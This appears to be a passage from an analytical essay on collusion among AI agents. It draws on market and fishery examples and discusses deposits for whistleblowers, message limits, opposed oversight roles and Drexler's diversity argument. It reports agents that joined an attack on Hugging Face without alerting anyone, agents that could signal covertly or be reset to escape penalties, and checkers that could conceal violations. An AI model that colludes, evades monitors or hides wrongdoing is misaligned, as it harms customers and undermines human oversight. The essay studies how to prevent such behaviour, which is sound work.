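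That is also its main weakness. If A cuts its price because its supplies have become cheaper, and B does the same to compete, the platform would pay to protect A from ordinary competition. Banerjee suggests counting only price drops above a certain size, or letting sellers announce that they are about to leave a cartel, but warns that they might abuse such announcements. Two shops could also stage a pair of tiny price cuts and share the payments. Banerjee replies that no court would enforce such a deal, but agents with an automated payment system may not need one.

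In the bay, the same rule would guarantee 6 to the first fleet that filled its nets. That would end the restraint that protects the fish, so a platform or regulator should use the rule only where people are entitled to independent conduct.

### False reports, copies and resets

Paying agents to report collusion gives them a reason to make false reports. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a remedy for embodied agents, such as robots. Agents pay deposits in advance, and a whistleblower receives the deposits of the colluders it reported if its evidence holds up, but faces a penalty if its report fails. A cryptographic signature hides which member of the group made the report, and the whistleblower appears to be punished along with the others, which makes retaliation harder.

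Requiring whistleblowers to pay a deposit can discourage false reports, but a true report doesn't establish that anyone was wronged. For example, a whistleblower could prove that two fishing fleets had agreed to limit their catches. A scheme that checked only whether the agreement existed would punish the fleets even if they had made it to conserve fish.

Agents that can be copied or reset create another difficulty. As Idowu and colleagues note, a developer could replace a penalised agent with a version whose parameters differ by 1% and claim a clean record for it. It seems better to take deposits and fines from principals, who can't reset themselves so easily. Copies may also be less likely to expect a partner to confess first. Many of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that their partner was very similar, and two copies might reason the same way about staying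 silent.

If the reward for reporting collusion is too generous, agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other. A simple reporting channel with no reward avoids this problem and puts very little burden on honest teams, as long as reports are reviewed before any penalty. It might have helped in the Hugging Face attack, where some agents considered alerting a human but saw no easy way to do so.

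### Limits on information and changes of partner

The longer a breach goes unanswered, the more patient agents have to be to keep colluding. In the repeated game from the first section, suppose a breacher can earn 6 per round for *k* rounds before anyone responds. Holding back is then worthwhile only if *wᵏ* ≥ 0.5, where *w* is the weight an agent gives the next round. Lengthening the delay from one round to ten raises the minimum *w* from 0.5 to about 0.93. A platform could therefore make collusion harder by delaying the data that sellers receive about one another, but a delay in catch reports would make it equally hard for the fleets to trust each other.

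Some information is useful mainly to rivals, and withholding it does much less harm. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. Customers could still see the prices they would pay. A similar limit on AI agents would allow messages about deliveries or software faults but not about future prices. But agents might still signal through the timing or order of their actions, and the learning agents in Arslan and colleagues' experiment reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices.

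A blanket limit on messages would hinder a team that needs to talk, such as the agents that searched for software flaws on Anthropic's forum. *Sticky Collusion* mentions earlier work in which monitoring combined with message limits reduced coordination in auctions. Although that is desirable in an auction, reducing coordination in a hospital would often be harmful.

Changing partners has a similar drawback. It can break up collusion that depends on shared history, but a new member of a coding team has to learn the project before it can help. Replacing an agent with one just as inclined to set high prices may not help customers either, as the pilot in *Sticky Collusion* showed. Adding new competitors is more promising. According to Idowu and colleagues, the arrival of a fourth operator in the French mobile market in 2012 led the three established firms to launch cheap brands they had previously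 avoided.

A platform can also send more customers to whichever seller cuts its price. Banerjee objects that one seller may be unable to supply them all, and that buyers lose variety even if nobody was colluding.

Using different models seems to protect only weakly against collusion when the models all have the same goal. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, collusion without rules had an average severity of 3.22 in mixed pairs, compared with 2.98 in pairs of the same model. Mixed teams may catch more of each other's mistakes in useful work, but they can also fail because they follow different conventions, like the two simulated drivers in the first section.

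### Opposed roles

Giving agents different tasks may matter more than running them on different models. Whoever does the work should not control how it is checked. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who train agents for performance should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that overseeing agents should have no stake in the reward of the agents they watch. An operator can also prevent working agents and overseeing agents from communicating privately. This slows the work somewhat, and the overseer may misunderstand a decision because it lacks context. But working agents can still talk to each other, so separate oversight interferes less with teamwork than a general limit on messages.

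K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a broader safety argument on this idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considers systems that answer questions rather than pursue goals of their own. The version of his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* is that collusion tends to become harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. Such roles include auditors, competitors and red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. If people can prevent collusion this way, they could use very capable AI to help solve safety problems without having to trust any single system.

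A simple calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose 20 systems check a dangerous plan, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 90%, because the other 19 checkers add nothing.

A standard objection is that capable models trained by similar methods may be closer to the second case, whatever roles people give them. According to *Just to restate the standard argument against*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, many kinds of AI system could exist in principle, but developers may not be able to reach many of them by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The comment concedes that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate with one another, so the disagreement is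 mostly about very capable systems, on which there is little direct evidence.

The behavior of current models gives some support to both sides. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of the alliances that two other models proposed, as Drexler would hope. But among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the ones that refused to take part did not alert anyone. A refusal protects outsiders only if it stops the plan or somebody hears about it, so checkers need a reason to report problems as well as a different view of them. The attack is weak evidence about how a panel of different models with opposed tasks would behave, because nearly all of those agents ran on one model and had the same task.

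Drexler's argument depends on checkers being independent, which developers could measure by planting violations in ordinary work and counting how often several checkers miss or conceal the same one. They should also include useful joint plans that look suspicious, because a checker rewarded only for finding faults will probably object to those too.

### Permission with conditions

A platform or regulator could allow agents to coordinate under certain conditions rather than try to suppress all coordination. It could require them to disclose an arrangement to those affected, state its purpose, let outsiders object, and take outsiders' interests into account in their goals. These conditions would matter mainly where agents serve different principals or affect outsiders. They would matter less when a company's coding agents divide up its own work, because the company has already consented.

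Disclosure would let the town check whether the fleets kept to their catch limit, but it wouldn't by itself lower the shops' prices. An announcement to customers also reaches the rival shop, which could make a cartel easier to run. The agents should therefore disclose an arrangement and its terms without publishing plans for future prices.

A stated purpose helps if someone can check it. The fleets could promise to keep the fish stock above a certain level and to end the limit when the stock recovers. If the stock recovered and catches stayed small, the town would have reason to suspect that the fleets now wanted scarcity for its own sake. The shops could say they were preventing a ruinous price war. They would need to show that such a war was likely and would leave customers worse off, though a competition court would reject that defence anyway.

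The right to object is harder to design. In the version with a fish wholesaler, the fleets' restraint costs the wholesaler 3 a season, so giving it a veto might end the conservation agreement. But the fleets gain 4 between them and could pay the wholesaler 3 in compensation. Each fleet would then earn 2.5, still more than the 2 it earns when both fish without restraint. The shops also gain 4 between them, but their customers lose 7, so the shops can't compensate them and still profit. A rule that let agents go ahead only if they compensated objectors would keep the fleets' agreement worthwhile but make the shops' agreement unprofitable.

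But compensation can make an agreement less stable. If a fleet that breaks the agreement also stops paying, the weight it must put on the next season for the agreement to hold rises from 0.5 to (6 − 2.5)/(6 − 2), or about 0.88. The town gains 4 from the restraint, so it could avoid this problem by paying the wholesaler itself.

The people with the best complaint may be the least likely to make it. The wholesaler is a single business and will notice a loss of 3, but the customers' loss of 7 may be spread over thousands of people, none of whom loses enough to complain. To keep a right to object from mainly protecting whoever is best organised, an independent body would have to object on the customers' behalf. It would also have to dismiss claims from people who have lost something they had no right to, such as weak competition from a rival.

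The agents' goals could include a limit to protect outsiders. The agents would have to end any arrangement that left outsiders worse off than if the agents had acted independently, unless those outsiders had accepted compensation. The fleets could continue, because the town gets 5 instead of 1 and the wholesaler has been paid. The shops would have to stop, because their customers get 3 instead of 10. Nobody would have to decide how much a customer's gain is worth compared with a shop's profit, but the limit would still require a baseline and honest measurements. Someone independent would have to check the results, because outsiders can't easily inspect an agent's goal and its principal may change it later.

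These conditions could solve the problem with penalties described at the start of this section. If the overseer exempts arrangements that have passed a review, it can punish hidden coordination severely without deterring the fleets from useful cooperation. In the notation used there, *f* falls while *p* can stay high. But the exemption would attract cheats. Two shops might register a plan to share delivery vans and then use the same channel to discuss prices, so the overseer would have to check how they used their permission. Review takes time, while agents may form a team in seconds, so the overseer would need to approve routine kinds of cooperation in advance and individually review arrangements that affect prices or outsiders.

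No one seems to have published a test of such a system. Researchers could run one by adding "approved cooperation" to the statuses in a governance graph, then applying the same rules to a market and a shared fishery. They would need to record what buyers pay and what happens to the fish, as well as how often the agents coordinate.
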